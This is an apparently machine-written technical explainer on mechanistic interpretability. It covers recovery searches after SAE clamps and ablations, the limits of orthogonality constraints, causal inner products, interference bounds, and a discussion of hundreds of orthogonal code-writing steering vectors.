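# Telling a Genuine Bypass from a Reversal When Testing Edits to a Model's Internals

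## What an edit claims, and four ways a suppressed behaviour can return

Mechanistic interpretability explains what a neural network does by describing the computation inside it. Researchers propose that some internal component carries a piece of information or drives a behaviour, then test the proposal with an edit, which is a deliberate change to the model's internal state or weights. If the proposal is right, the edit should remove or alter the behaviour. The method resembles lesion studies in neuroscience, except that the experimenter can read and overwrite every number in the network.

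After an edit has suppressed a behaviour, some researchers now also run an optimisation procedure to find a further change, often a small one, that restores the behaviour. Any such return is a recovery, whatever its cause. The model may have had another way of producing the behaviour all along, the search may have undone the edit, or the search may have written the answer in by itself. These cases look the same from the output alone.

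### The residual stream, features and sparse autoencoders

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, splits text into tokens and keeps a long vector of numbers at each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel. Every layer reads from the stream through a linear projection, computes something, and adds the result back. At any depth, the stream is therefore the sum of the token embedding and everything the earlier layers wrote. Information stays there until a later layer deletes it.

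The individual coordinates of the stream have no special meaning, because rotating the whole space, along with the matrices that act on it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Researchers look for directions instead. In the simplest case, a feature is a direction in this space, and its strength on a given token is the dot product of that direction with the stream. Models seem to represent more features than the stream has dimensions by using directions that are almost perpendicular.

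A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a trained dictionary that tries to recover those directions. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from the company Anthropic. For an internal state $x$, the encoder computes a strength for each feature $i$, and the decoder rebuilds the state from those strengths:

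$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The vector $w_i$ is the encoder direction, which the SAE uses to read the feature, and $d_i$ is the decoder direction, which it uses to write the feature back. These equations allow the two directions to differ. The rebuilt state $\hat{x}$ is an approximation, and the difference $x - \hat{x}$ is the SAE remainder. In the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65 per cent of the variance, so up to about a third of the variance could be in the remainder, which no feature describes.

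The running example is one of the paper's test cases, an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The correct completion is "Sacramento". Templeton and colleagues set each active feature to zero in turn and measured how much this weakened the model's preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany". The five features with the largest effects corresponded to Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. Templeton and colleagues describe the example as somewhat cherry-picked, and other prompts gave less tidy lists.

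### Four kinds of edit

A clamp holds chosen SAE features at a fixed value, often zero. Simply swapping the state for its reconstruction would throw the remainder away and disturb the model for reasons unrelated to the feature. Templeton's team therefore changes only the reconstruction and adds the remainder back untouched, a recipe that Cui, Shen and Yang (2026), in *SAE Interventions are Unreliable*, follow as standard practice:

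$$x_{\text{edited}} = \hat{x}_{\text{clamped}} + (x - \hat{x})$$

Here $\hat{x}_{\text{clamped}}$ is the decoder's output after the features in a chosen set $S$ take their new values $c_i$. The decoder is linear, so every unclamped term cancels and the formula reduces to

$$x_{\text{edited}} = x + \sum_{i \in S} \bigl(c_i - f_i(x)\bigr)\, d_i$$

A clamp thus shifts the state along the decoder directions of the selected features, and the rest of the state passes on to the later layers. If the SAE re-encodes the edited state, a clamped feature's reading may not be exactly $c_i$, because it depends on how much $w_i$ and $d_i$ overlap. The natural baseline for drift (how far the edited features move during a recovery) is therefore their reading just after the edit.

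Directional ablation needs no SAE. It takes a unit direction $\hat{r}$ and subtracts the state's component along it:

$$x \leftarrow x - (x \cdot \hat{r})\,\hat{r}$$

*From Directions to Cones* (2025) applies this ablation at every layer and token position, which prevents the model from representing that direction in its residual stream. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) takes a direction found at layer 40 and projects it out at all 80 layers, because later layers could write the component back after an ablation or clamp at a single layer.

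Unlike the other methods, which suppress a state, activation patching copies a state from one run into another. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) describes running the model on two closely matched inputs, saving a component's activation during one run, inserting it into the other, and measuring the change in output. With the capital-city prompt, the matched input might concern a player from a New York team. If a state copied from the Bryant run moves the answer from Albany towards Sacramento, that state carried relevant information. Whole-state patching copies the entire vector at one place and involves no learning.

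All these edits act while the model runs and disappear when the experimenter switches them off. Unlearning instead changes the weights to remove specified knowledge, usually with the aim of producing a model that behaves as if it had been trained without the relevant data. *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* (2026) compares unlearned models with retrained ones by replacing the response of selected features in an unlearned model with the corresponding response from its retrained partner. Edited weights don't hold any feature at a set value, so an auditor has to decide what would count as undoing the edit.

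### Causal handles and complete bottlenecks

A successful edit can support either of two claims. The weaker claim is that the features affect the behaviour, which makes them what Cui and colleagues call a causal handle. The stronger claim is that the behaviour cannot occur without them, which would make them a complete bottleneck.

Even the weaker claim needs a control, because almost any large disturbance will change what a model writes. *From Behavior to Mechanism* ablated a random direction as well as the fitted one, in two complementary halves of its test. Ablating the random direction changed the text of 42 of 50 completions in one half and 44 of 50 in the other, but the derailed responses under study persisted. Ablating the fitted direction left only 9 derailed responses in the first half and 5 in the second. As a related check, *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally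 Load-Bearing* (2026) also ablates a direction that had failed its validation test. If removing this rejected direction changed the behaviour too, the edit would be disturbing the model in some generic way.

The surviving derailments show how much the two claims differ. The fitted direction works well for controlling the behaviour, though it carries most of that behaviour, not all of it. Finding this out required no search.

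Recovery bears only on the stronger claim, that the edited feature is a bottleneck. Suppose that clamping the California feature changes the answer from "Sacramento" to "Albany", and that a search then restores "Sacramento". The weaker claim still holds, because the clamp did change the answer. The bottleneck claim is that no other route to the answer exists, so a single genuine route around the feature refutes it.

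There are general reasons to doubt that small sets of features form bottlenecks. In an example Mueller borrows from philosophy, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have shattered it. The bottle still breaks if either throw is removed, so a test that removes one cause at a time finds no cause. In a related pattern, preemption, one cause blocks another that would otherwise have acted, and the blocked cause takes effect only after the first is removed. Mueller sees no prior reason to expect neurons, attention heads or SAE features to be bottlenecks, though the whole residual vector at the end of a layer can serve as one.

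It is less clear how common such redundancy is in practice. *Representation in large language models* (2025) calls it ubiquitous in neural networks. Mueller is more cautious about language models, noting that preemption had documented examples by 2024 but strictly simultaneous redundant causes had none, and that the effects of several components pushing the same way will often just add up. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), removing the attention heads that mainly supply the right name in a sentence-completion task lowered the answer's margin only from 2.57 to 2.29, because backup heads roughly tripled their contribution. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed a circuit from each of four models and searched the rest of the network for a replacement. The best candidate scored below 0.001 on a faithfulness measure for which the original circuits had to reach 0.85. A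 failed search with one discovery method is weak evidence that no backup exists, but the result suggests that redundancy varies with the behaviour and has to be tested each time.

Patching cannot settle the matter either. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) shows, in an idealised model, that patching one component can flip a decision even when deleting any one component does not. In an example with three components, each contributes −1 to a score, and a negative total means "Albany". Deleting one leaves −2, so the answer is still "Albany". Replacing one with its value from a run in which it contributes +3 brings the total to +1, and the answer becomes "Sacramento". The results differ because patching changes the score by the difference between the component's contributions in the two runs, while deletion only removes its contribution in the present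 run.

The word "complete" can also mislead. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, defines a completeness test that replaces everything outside a proposed explanation with baseline values and checks whether the behaviour survives. Passing the test shows that the proposed parts are enough to produce the behaviour, but not that they are the only parts that could. Zhao notes that several circuits may implement the same behaviour.

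### Four explanations of a recovery

Cui's team states the bottleneck condition in terms of search: once the clamp is active, no admissible change to the residual stream should restore the behaviour. The test depends heavily on which changes count as admissible. If any change were allowed, a search could overwrite the state with one that produces any answer, and every edit would fail for reasons that have little to do with the edit. What we can conclude about an edit from a recovery therefore depends on how the behaviour was restored.

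The capital-city example can illustrate all four possibilities. Suppose that clamping the California feature to zero makes the model answer "Albany", and that an optimiser then finds a vector that restores "Sacramento" when added to the internal state. This scenario is hypothetical, since the published experiment measured a weaker preference for "Sacramento" and did not report a switch to "Albany".

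In a **reversal**, the added vector pushes the California feature's reading back up towards its old value, and the answer returns because the feature has returned. This is consistent with the feature being a complete bottleneck, and if anything it strengthens the case that the feature is a handle for controlling the answer. It doesn't show whether the model could have produced the answer without the feature. Orthogonality constraints, which stop the search from moving along the encoder directions, are meant to prevent reversal, and drift measurements are meant to detect it.

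**Indirect reversal.** The California feature still reads zero at the clamped layer, but the added vector re-creates its effect further on, perhaps by activating a representation of California that a later layer uses. This can happen because the feature's encoder and decoder directions differ, and because later layers read the stream through their own projections. The clamp has failed to control the behaviour, and anyone who relied on that one reading as a safeguard has reason to worry. The scientific claim may still be correct, since the answer could still depend on the model's representation of California, which the edit blocked in only one place. Feature maps based on the Jacobian (the matrix of first derivatives, which gives the effect of a small change in each input on each output) can track the monitored features at later layers, and replaying parts of the recovery separately can help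 show which part restores the behaviour.

In a **bypass**, the model reaches "Sacramento" without using the state of California, for example through a stored association between the Lakers and their rivals in Sacramento. Only this explanation refutes the bottleneck claim in the sense that matters for understanding the model. Even then, the unedited model may never use this route, which could stay inactive until a search forces activity through it. Replay of parts, together with comparison against the unedited network, also helps test this explanation.

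In **injection**, the added vector only raises the output score of the token "Sacramento". The same search might just as easily have produced "Boise", or "Sacramento" in a model that had never seen the fact. This recovery could happen even if the edit had completely erased the fact, so it isn't evidence for or against the edit. Negative controls test for injection by running the same search where there is nothing to recover, and fidelity measures test for it by comparing the recovered behaviour in detail with the original. A search can supply a one-word answer much more easily than a long and accurate explanation.

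A single added vector can do several of these things at once, so it is better to measure how much each one contributes than to treat them as exclusive categories. Ruling out one explanation also doesn't establish another. Low drift counts against reversal, but a bypass, an injection and an indirect reversal can all leave the edited features exactly where the clamp put them.

### Valid flips

Any recovery rate needs a denominator. The appropriate one is the set of valid flips, the test cases in which the unedited model shows the behaviour and the edited model does not. If $B$ equals 1 when the behaviour is present and 0 otherwise, Cui and colleagues write the set as

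$$V = \{x : B(M(x)) = 1,\; B(M_{\text{edited}}(x)) = 0\}$$

where $M$ is the original model and $M_{\text{edited}}$ the same model under the edit. The first condition drops cases with no behaviour to restore, such as a capital the model never got right. The second drops cases where the edit had no effect.

Ineffective edits are common enough to distort a recovery rate that includes answers the edit never changed. In a preliminary check for *Many Are My Names* (2026), ablating a single SAE feature rarely changed a behaviour already known to be tied to that feature. If the unedited model answers 100 questions correctly, an edit disrupts 20 of those answers, and a search then restores 10, counting every correct answer after the search gives 90 per cent, while the recovery rate on valid flips is 50 per cent (10 of 20). An edit that did nothing would score 100 per cent on the first count, and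 a reader could mistake it for a full recovery.

Which examples to filter out depends on what the test is meant to measure. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* studies whether a model gives way on an answer, but its ablation also affects the model's first reply. It therefore compares only questions that the model answered correctly both with and without the ablation, so that a change in initial accuracy is not mistaken for a change in capitulation.

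Filtering for valid flips has drawbacks. The set of valid flips can be small, which makes the recovery rates uncertain. The set also depends on the edit. A stronger clamp may flip many more cases than a weak one, so their recovery rates are measured on different sets of questions and are hard to compare. If the model samples its words at random, some flips also happen by chance. A second run without any search might bring "Sacramento" back, so researchers need to run the edited model repeatedly without the search before crediting the search with a recovery.

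## What an orthogonality constraint guarantees, and what it leaves open

The easiest way for a search to restore a suppressed behaviour is often to reverse the edit. An orthogonality constraint rules this out by requiring the perturbation (the vector the search adds to the edited state) to be perpendicular to the edited features' encoder directions. This guarantee is exact, but narrower than readers might expect from the word "orthogonal".

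### The projection and its proof

Suppose an edit clamps $k$ features. Let $A$ be the matrix whose columns are these features' encoder directions $w_i$. Before applying ReLU, the SAE computes a pre-activation for each feature, $p_i(x) = w_i \cdot x + b_i$. A perturbation $\delta$ changes $p_i$ by $w_i \cdot \delta$, so all $k$ pre-activations stay fixed exactly when $A^\top \delta = 0$.

Cui and colleagues impose this condition during a gradient search. At each step they take the gradient $g$ of a loss that falls as the behaviour returns, and multiply it by

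$$P = I - A(A^\top A)^{+}A^\top$$

The superscript $+$ denotes the pseudo-inverse, which equals the ordinary inverse when one exists and is still defined when some encoder directions are linear combinations of others. Multiplying $g$ by $P$ removes the part in the span of the encoder directions and keeps the rest.

To prove that this works, multiply $P$ by $A^\top$:

$$A^\top P = A^\top - (A^\top A)(A^\top A)^{+}A^\top$$

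For any matrix $G$, the product $GG^{+}$ projects onto the column space of $G$. The column space of $A^\top A$ is the same as that of $A^\top$, so here the product leaves $A^\top$ unchanged and $A^\top P = 0$. Every projected step therefore satisfies the constraint, and so does any sum of such steps. A search that starts from $\delta = 0$ ends with

$$p_i(x_{\text{edited}} + \delta) = p_i(x_{\text{edited}}) + w_i \cdot \delta = p_i(x_{\text{edited}})$$

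Shrinking $\delta$ to respect a size limit, as Cui et al. also do, preserves orthogonality. An optimiser such as Adam, which rescales each coordinate separately, would break it unless the experimenter projects each step after the rescaling.

The proof covers pre-activations at one layer. With ReLU, or with a learned threshold for each feature as in *Steering LLMs?* (2026), a feature's reading depends only on its own pre-activation, so the reading stays fixed too. Some SAEs instead keep only the $K$ strongest features on each token. In these SAEs, a perturbation that weakens other features can bring an edited feature back into the top $K$ without changing its pre-activation, so the guarantee fails.

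When the guarantee holds, low drift is expected. In a small test on six answer flips, Cui and colleagues measured zero drift with the projection at every perturbation size they tried, while the average without it reached 2.25. The zero confirms that the projection works as intended, but it doesn't show how the answer was recovered. One of the team's metrics, activation drift, is the distance from the value the clamp was meant to set, so even a perfectly constrained recovery can show some drift if the clamp missed that value.

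### How much room the constraint leaves

If 20 features are clamped in a state of 2,048 dimensions, their encoder directions span at most 20 dimensions, which leaves at least 2,028 free, or 99 per cent of the space. Twenty is the largest number of features in what Cui's team calls the stable range of its refusal tests. The team applies the constraint separately at each token position, so a search over ten positions would have at least 20,280 numbers to adjust.

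To first order, a perturbation $\delta$ changes the loss by $g \cdot \delta$, where $g$ is the gradient. The constraint rules out every helpful perturbation only if $Pg = 0$, which means that $g$ is a combination of the 20 encoder directions. That is very unlikely unless the later layers read the state in almost the same way as the SAE does. For a gradient pointing in a random direction, the projection would remove about 1 per cent of its squared length on average. Even if half of the squared length lay in the encoder span, the projected gradient would keep 71 per cent of its length, and the search would need a perturbation only about 1.4 times as large for the same first-order gain.

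So the constraint alone restricts a search very little. We should expect many recoveries to satisfy it, especially since many mutually orthogonal vectors can have the same effect on a model.

### A recovery that the constraint permits

This example uses made-up numbers for illustration. The original state is $x = (4, 2)$, and one feature has encoder direction $w = (1, 0.5)$, decoder direction $d = (0.6, 0.8)$ and no bias, so the feature's activation is $4 + 1 = 5$. Clamping the activation to zero subtracts $5d = (3, 4)$ from the state. A search then adds $\delta = (-2, 4)$, which is orthogonal to the encoder direction because $-2 + 2 = 0$.

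| Stage | State | Feature's reading | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (4, 2) | 5 | 2 |
| After the clamp | (1, −2) | 0 | −2 |
| After the perturbation | (−1, 2) | 0 | 2 |

Suppose that a later component reads only the second coordinate. The clamp changed this component's input from 2 to −2, and the perturbation changes it back to 2. If the answer "Sacramento" depends on that component, the answer can return while the California feature stays at zero. The perturbation would then satisfy the encoder constraint even though it may be an indirect reversal. It may not be one, because the first coordinate is now −1 instead of 4, so any other component that reads that coordinate receives a very different input.

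Real models have many such components. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) traces how a feature's decoder direction passes through the next layer's attention heads, each of which reads the stream through its own query and key matrices. These matrices need not read the same directions as the SAE's encoder.

Two further conditions in Cui and colleagues' formulation would not detect the problem either. The team measures both after the search instead of enforcing them. The first limits how far the edited features' readings move from their set values. The second multiplies those movements by the decoder directions and limits the result. Although the second uses the decoder directions, both depend on changes in the encoder's readings, which have not moved in this example. Only a limit on the size of $\delta$ could exclude the perturbation.

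Removing the part of the decoder direction $d$ that lies along the encoder direction $w$ leaves $Pd = (-0.2, 0.4)$, and the perturbation $\delta$ is ten times this vector. The search has moved along the part of $d$ that the encoder does not read, even though the cosine between $d$ and $w$ is 0.89, where 1 would mean that they were parallel. Liu and Deng report high alignment between encoder and decoder vectors in SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, which makes this gap smaller. Perfect alignment would close it, but a perturbation orthogonal to $w$ could still restore the old input to a component that reads the second coordinate, because that component's reading direction would not be parallel to $w$.

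Reading and writing directions can also differ for a good statistical reason. In a two-coordinate example from *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026), the first coordinate contains the signal and noise, and the second contains only noise. The best linear reader still gives the second coordinate some weight, because its noise helps cancel the correlated noise in the first. An encoder trained to detect a feature among many others has a similar task. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025), a study of vision networks, reverses the SAE names, using "decoding directions" for what an SAE's encoder contains and "encoding directions" for what its decoder contains.

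### Constraining the decoder directions instead, or as well

An experimenter could also require $\delta$ to be orthogonal to the decoder directions, since the clamp shifts the state along them. The comparison below is again an original analysis derived from the algebra. Its last column assumes 20 features and 2,048 dimensions.

| Perturbation orthogonal to | What this excludes | What it still allows | Free dimensions |
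|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder directions | Any change in the edited features' pre-activations | Movement along the part of a decoder direction that the encoder does not read | At least 2,028 |
| Decoder directions | Any component along the directions in which the clamp moved the state | Turning the edited features back on | At least 2,028 |
| Both | Both of the above | Restoring a later component's input through some other direction | At least 2,008 |

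The decoder constraint is a poor substitute for the encoder constraint because it can allow a plain reversal. In the two-coordinate example, $\delta = (3, -2.25)$ is orthogonal to $d$, because $1.8 - 1.8 = 0$, but it moves the clamped state to $(4, -4.25)$, where the feature's value is 1.875.

Using both constraints is better and removes at most another 20 dimensions from the space of allowed perturbations. In the earlier example, the two constraints together would rule out every nonzero perturbation, but only because the state has just two dimensions. A third coordinate makes room for one. Suppose this coordinate is initially zero, the feature neither reads nor writes it, and the later component reads the sum of the second and third coordinates. The component's input is then 2 originally and −2 after the clamp. Adding $(0, 0, 4)$ brings it back to 2, and this perturbation is orthogonal to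 both the encoder and the decoder direction.

Both constraints allow the perturbation because neither refers to the later component. To exclude indirect reversal, a constraint has to account for what later layers read. The Jacobian projection used for edits across several layers is based on this idea.

### Why orthogonal need not mean causally separate

Orthogonality to a feature does not by itself show that a perturbation works through something unrelated to that feature. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) explain why in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely without the other. Language and gender are separable, because the words "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not, because a word cannot undergo both changes independently.

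A language model turns its context into a final vector $\lambda$ and gives each possible next word a vector $\gamma$. The probability of a word is proportional to $\exp(\lambda \cdot \gamma)$. If we replace every $\gamma$ by $T\gamma$ and every $\lambda$ by $T^{-\top}\lambda$, where $T$ is any invertible matrix, all the dot products stay the same, so the model makes identical predictions. But the angles between word vectors can change. For example, if $T$ sends $(1, 0)$ to itself and $(0, 1)$ to $(1, 1)$, two perpendicular directions end up 45 degrees apart. Training depends only on the predictions, so it does not determine which directions count as perpendicular. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) makes the related point that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same.

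Park and colleagues therefore look for a different inner product, one that gives zero for every pair of causally separable concepts. They call this a causal inner product. To estimate one, they assume that knowing one concept's value for a random vocabulary word says almost nothing about a separable concept's value. For example, learning that a word is French should not reveal whether it refers to a man or a woman. This leads to

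$$\langle \gamma, \gamma' \rangle_C = \gamma^\top \,\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\, \gamma'$$

where $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)$ is the covariance of the word vectors across the vocabulary. The assumption does not single out this formula. It leaves as many free parameters as the space has dimensions, and Park's team chose the simplest setting without a principle for preferring it.

The choice of inner product matters less for encoder constraints than for decoder constraints. The condition $w_i \cdot \delta = 0$ pairs a reading direction with a change in the state, so if we transform the states by $T$ and adjust the encoder to match, the same perturbations remain allowed. The condition $d_i \cdot \delta = 0$ compares two changes in the state, so the perturbations it allows depend on the inner product we choose. A size limit on $\delta$ also depends on that choice. Park and colleagues prove a similar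 asymmetry. If two concepts are separable, the direction that changes one has an ordinary dot product of zero with the direction that measures the other, but the two measuring directions are guaranteed to be orthogonal only under the causal inner product.

How much the choice of inner product matters in practice varies by model. Across 27 concepts in LLaMA-2-7B, an open model from Meta, Park's team found that separable concepts were mostly near-orthogonal under the causal inner product and, to their surprise, under the ordinary one. In Google's Gemma-2B, the ordinary inner product failed to capture the concepts' meaning, while the causal one still worked. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation for the LLaMA result in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*. In their simplified model of next-word prediction, gradient descent tends to make unrelated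 concepts almost perpendicular under the ordinary inner product, but they warn that the conditions for this can fail in real language models.

The evidence for the causal inner product also faces a serious objection. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that the orthogonality Park's team observed appears practically everywhere, including where it should not. Random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so a near-zero inner product is weak evidence that two concepts are causally separate. Park and colleagues also do not address intermediate layers, where clamps usually act. A recovery test therefore has no well-supported inner product for inferring that a direction orthogonal to the feature is causally separate from it.

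Ordinary length is an equally poor guide to causal effect. Liu and Deng zeroed pairs of features that were active at the same point in the same text and had decoder vectors of nearly equal length. In each pair, only one feature had a decoder direction that clearly favoured a group of related words. Across 16 tested layers in two models, removing that feature shifted the model's next-word distribution by a median of 0.02 to 0.38 in KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between distributions, while removing the other shifted it by 0.005 or less. The pairs were not matched on how strongly the features were active, which may account for some of the difference.

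### What almost orthogonal features guarantee

One response to overlapping features is to train an SAE whose features overlap as little as possible, but some overlap can be unavoidable. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) gives the simplest case, in which three independent concepts share two dimensions. They cannot all be perpendicular, so an intervention on one affects the others.

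Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, prove a bound on this interference in a simplified model. A state is the sum of $n$ unit-length decoder directions $d_j$ weighted by feature strengths $Z$, and the model reads each strength back by taking the dot product of the state with the same direction. A matrix $B$ and a softmax then turn the strengths into output probabilities. Miller's team increases one feature's strength by $s$ and compares the actual output $\hat{Y}$ with the output $Y$ that a perfectly isolated intervention would give. Their bound depends on the mean squared overlap between features:

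$$\mu = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{j}\sum_{k \ne j}(d_j \cdot d_k)^2$$

With $G$ for the matrix of all dot products between decoder directions, and averaging over which feature receives the intervention, the theorem states that

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_j \mathbb{E}\,\|Y^{(j)} - \hat{Y}^{(j)}\|^2 \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\|B\|^2\Big(\mathbb{E}\,\|(G - I)Z\|^2 + s^2(n-1)\mu\Big)$$

The first term in the large brackets is interference already present before the intervention, and the second is the interference that the intervention adds. The proof starts with the difference between the ideal and actual outputs. Before the softmax, this difference is $B(G - I)(Z + s e_j)$, where $e_j$ picks out feature $j$. After the softmax, it is at most half as long. Separating the $Z$ part from the $s$ part and averaging over features then gives the result.

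If all the features are exactly orthogonal, $G = I$ and interference disappears. But the result is an upper bound, so it does not prove that overlap must cause interference. In Miller and colleagues' numerical example, the measured mismatch was well below the bound.

The bound also becomes loose at realistic sizes. The paper's main experiment uses an SAE with 65,536 features in a 2,304-dimensional state. The Welch bound, which the paper cites, implies that $(n-1)\mu$ is at least $65{,}536/2{,}304 - 1 \approx 27.4$. Two features can typically overlap by as little as 0.02, but each feature has so many neighbours that the total remains large. Two probability distributions can differ by at most 2 in squared distance, so the theorem guarantees nothing once $\|B\|s$ exceeds about 0.4.

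The theorem also does not cover adversarial recovery, because it concerns a known change to one feature, whereas a search can add any vector that its constraints allow. The simplified model reads and writes each feature along the same direction, so it has no gap between encoder and decoder like the one in the worked example.

The experiments still suggest some practical benefit. Miller's team trained SAEs with different penalties on overlap, inserted each into the language model Gemma 2 2B, and fine-tuned the model around it. They then replaced one first-name feature with another while the model solved arithmetic word problems. Under the strongest penalty, the new name appeared in about 74.9 per cent of answers, compared with 62.2 per cent without a penalty, and accuracy stayed about the same. By a separate measure, the intervention disturbed the other features slightly less under the strongest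 penalty but more under the two weaker ones. In these models everything passes through the SAE, but an ordinary clamp adds the SAE remainder back, and making the features more orthogonal doesn't limit what a search can do in that remainder.

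## Experiments on whether orthogonal directions act independently

The worked examples prove that a perturbation can be orthogonal to an edited feature and still restore the feature's effect on later layers, but they don't show that a search in a real model would find one. An informal experiment from 2024 found hundreds of mutually orthogonal vectors with nearly the same effect, which suggests that such a search would succeed.

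### 800 orthogonal vectors that make a model write code

A steering vector is a vector that an experimenter adds to a model's residual stream to change what the model writes. *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* introduced a way to find such vectors without labelled examples, by training a perturbation of an early layer to change later activations as much as possible. In *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors*, Jacob G-W (2024) started with one of these vectors that made the small chat model Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat answer in Python, then used gradient descent to look for others like it.

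The search first adds the original vector at layer 8 and records the layer-16 state, averaged over the tokens of one prompt. It then trains a new layer-8 vector until the layer-16 average matches the recorded one. After every step, it projects the new vector to keep it orthogonal to the original and to every vector found so far. When training ends, the search starts again for another vector.

The model's state has 2,048 dimensions, so at most 2,048 vectors can be mutually orthogonal. The search produced 1,558 before new ones began shrinking to zero. Roughly the first 800 made the model write code, mostly in Python. They became less reliable in the late 800s, and after about the 1,030th, most no longer produced code.

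The new vectors that worked had norms of about 20, since nothing in the search penalised length. The original had a norm of 7, which the parent method fixes in advance. When G-W scaled some of the new vectors down to 7, the coding effect disappeared and the model answered as it would without steering.

G-W offered two main explanations but did not think either was fully correct. The first is redundancy, where a model keeps several orthogonal versions of a common feature such as code because it has to combine that feature with many others, and it uses whichever version interferes least. If so, more common features should have more vectors, although G-W doubted that a model would need 800 copies of anything. The second is that the vectors are adversarial and push the model into states it doesn't reach on ordinary text. The vectors' large norms support this explanation, but they also worked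 on other prompts, which is evidence against it.

The number of vectors per behaviour at first seemed to help decide between the two explanations. Output distributions stayed close to the original's for hundreds of coding vectors, but not for two rarer behaviours, writing as an alien species and setting science problems. G-W later examined the outputs directly and found about 800 working vectors for the rarer behaviours too, so this evidence no longer favours redundancy. G-W also proposed a more direct test, which is to let the model write code without steering and check whether any of the vectors are strongly present in its state.

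One commenter steered the model with each vector in turn, using a harmless question as the prompt, and compared the layer-16 states. The vectors were orthogonal at layer 8, but the states they produced at layer 16 were nearly parallel, while states produced with random vectors were not. The last vectors on the list gave less similar states, and they were also the ones that often failed to produce code.

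This similarity is partly a result of the search, which trained the vectors to match at layer 16, although on a different prompt. The parent method is a fairer test because it trains vectors to cause large downstream changes, not similar ones. Its developer compared two orthogonal vectors that both affected refusal. The downstream changes they caused had a cosine similarity of 0.52 across all tokens and 0.87 at the end of the prompt. The average over all pairs of vectors was 0.25, while random vectors would give almost zero.

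The commenter attributed the convergence to the nonlinear layers in between, but a linear map can produce it too. For example, a map that keeps only the first coordinate sends the orthogonal vectors $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ to the same output.

### How many orthogonal vectors can share one direction

Another commenter suggested that a single direction $d$ might make the model write code, and that each of the 800 vectors might contain a little of it. The commenter argued that in a space this large, a huge number of orthogonal vectors could each have a cosine of about 0.3 with $d$, and that larger norms would make this easier.

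A reply pointed out two mistakes. Cosine depends only on direction, so making a vector longer cannot raise it. Also, whatever the dimension of the space, at most 23 vectors can have a cosine of 0.3 with $d$ if they overlap with one another by at most 0.01. The first commenter withdrew the claims about cosines but kept the idea in terms of dot products, which do grow with length.

For exactly orthogonal vectors the limit has a short proof. If $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_m$ are orthogonal unit vectors, the squared components of a unit vector $d$ along them add up to at most 1. If every component is at least $\delta$, then

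$$m\,\delta^2 \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{m} (\theta_i \cdot d)^2 \;\le\; 1, \qquad\text{so}\qquad m \le \frac{1}{\delta^2}$$

At most 11 vectors can therefore have a cosine of 0.3, and 800 vectors cannot all have a cosine above 0.035. The figure in the discussion, after one correction, was 0.05 because the bound in the reply is about twice as loose as necessary.

A cosine of 0.035 can matter if the vectors are long. A vector of norm 20 would have a component of 0.7 along $d$, and the original vector, with norm 7, would have the same component with a cosine of 0.10. So one shared direction could account for all 800 vectors. It would also explain why the new vectors had to be longer and stopped working at norm 7.

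This account has two problems. First, in 2,048 dimensions a random vector typically has a cosine of about 0.022 with $d$, so 0.035 is not far above chance. Second, if only the component along $d$ mattered, at least one random vector in eighteen would make the model write code at norm 20. This prediction would be easy to check, but the low similarity of the layer-16 states under random vectors makes it look unlikely.

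The average of 20 vectors produced no code in G-W's test, which is also hard to explain. It has the same component along $d$ as a typical member, and much of the rest cancels out, so it should work at least as well. Another commenter noted that averaging $n$ orthogonal vectors of norm 20 gives a vector of norm $20/\sqrt{n}$, or about 7 when $n = 8$, and suggested scaling the average back up. The rescaled averages did produce code. But rescaling also enlarges the component along $d$, so the failure of the unscaled average is still evidence against the simplest linear account.

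### What this means for a claimed bypass

In the capital-city example, a vector that restores "Sacramento" without changing the California feature's reading could be a bypass or an indirect reversal. To produce an indirect reversal, the search only has to find another early input with the same later effect. G-W's search found about 800 such inputs, under a stricter orthogonality requirement than a recovery test imposes. Orthogonality at the clamped layer is therefore almost no evidence that the vector is a bypass rather than an indirect reversal.

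Limiting the perturbation's size would reduce this problem, since the vectors that worked were nearly three times as long as the original. Recovery searches also usually train on the output rather than an intermediate state, so the training puts less pressure on them to reproduce the feature's downstream effect exactly.

A match at a later layer also doesn't prove an indirect reversal, because any two routes to the same answer have to converge somewhere before the output. To identify an indirect reversal, we need to know whether they converge on a representation of California or only on the answer "Sacramento", and a cosine between whole states can't distinguish these cases.

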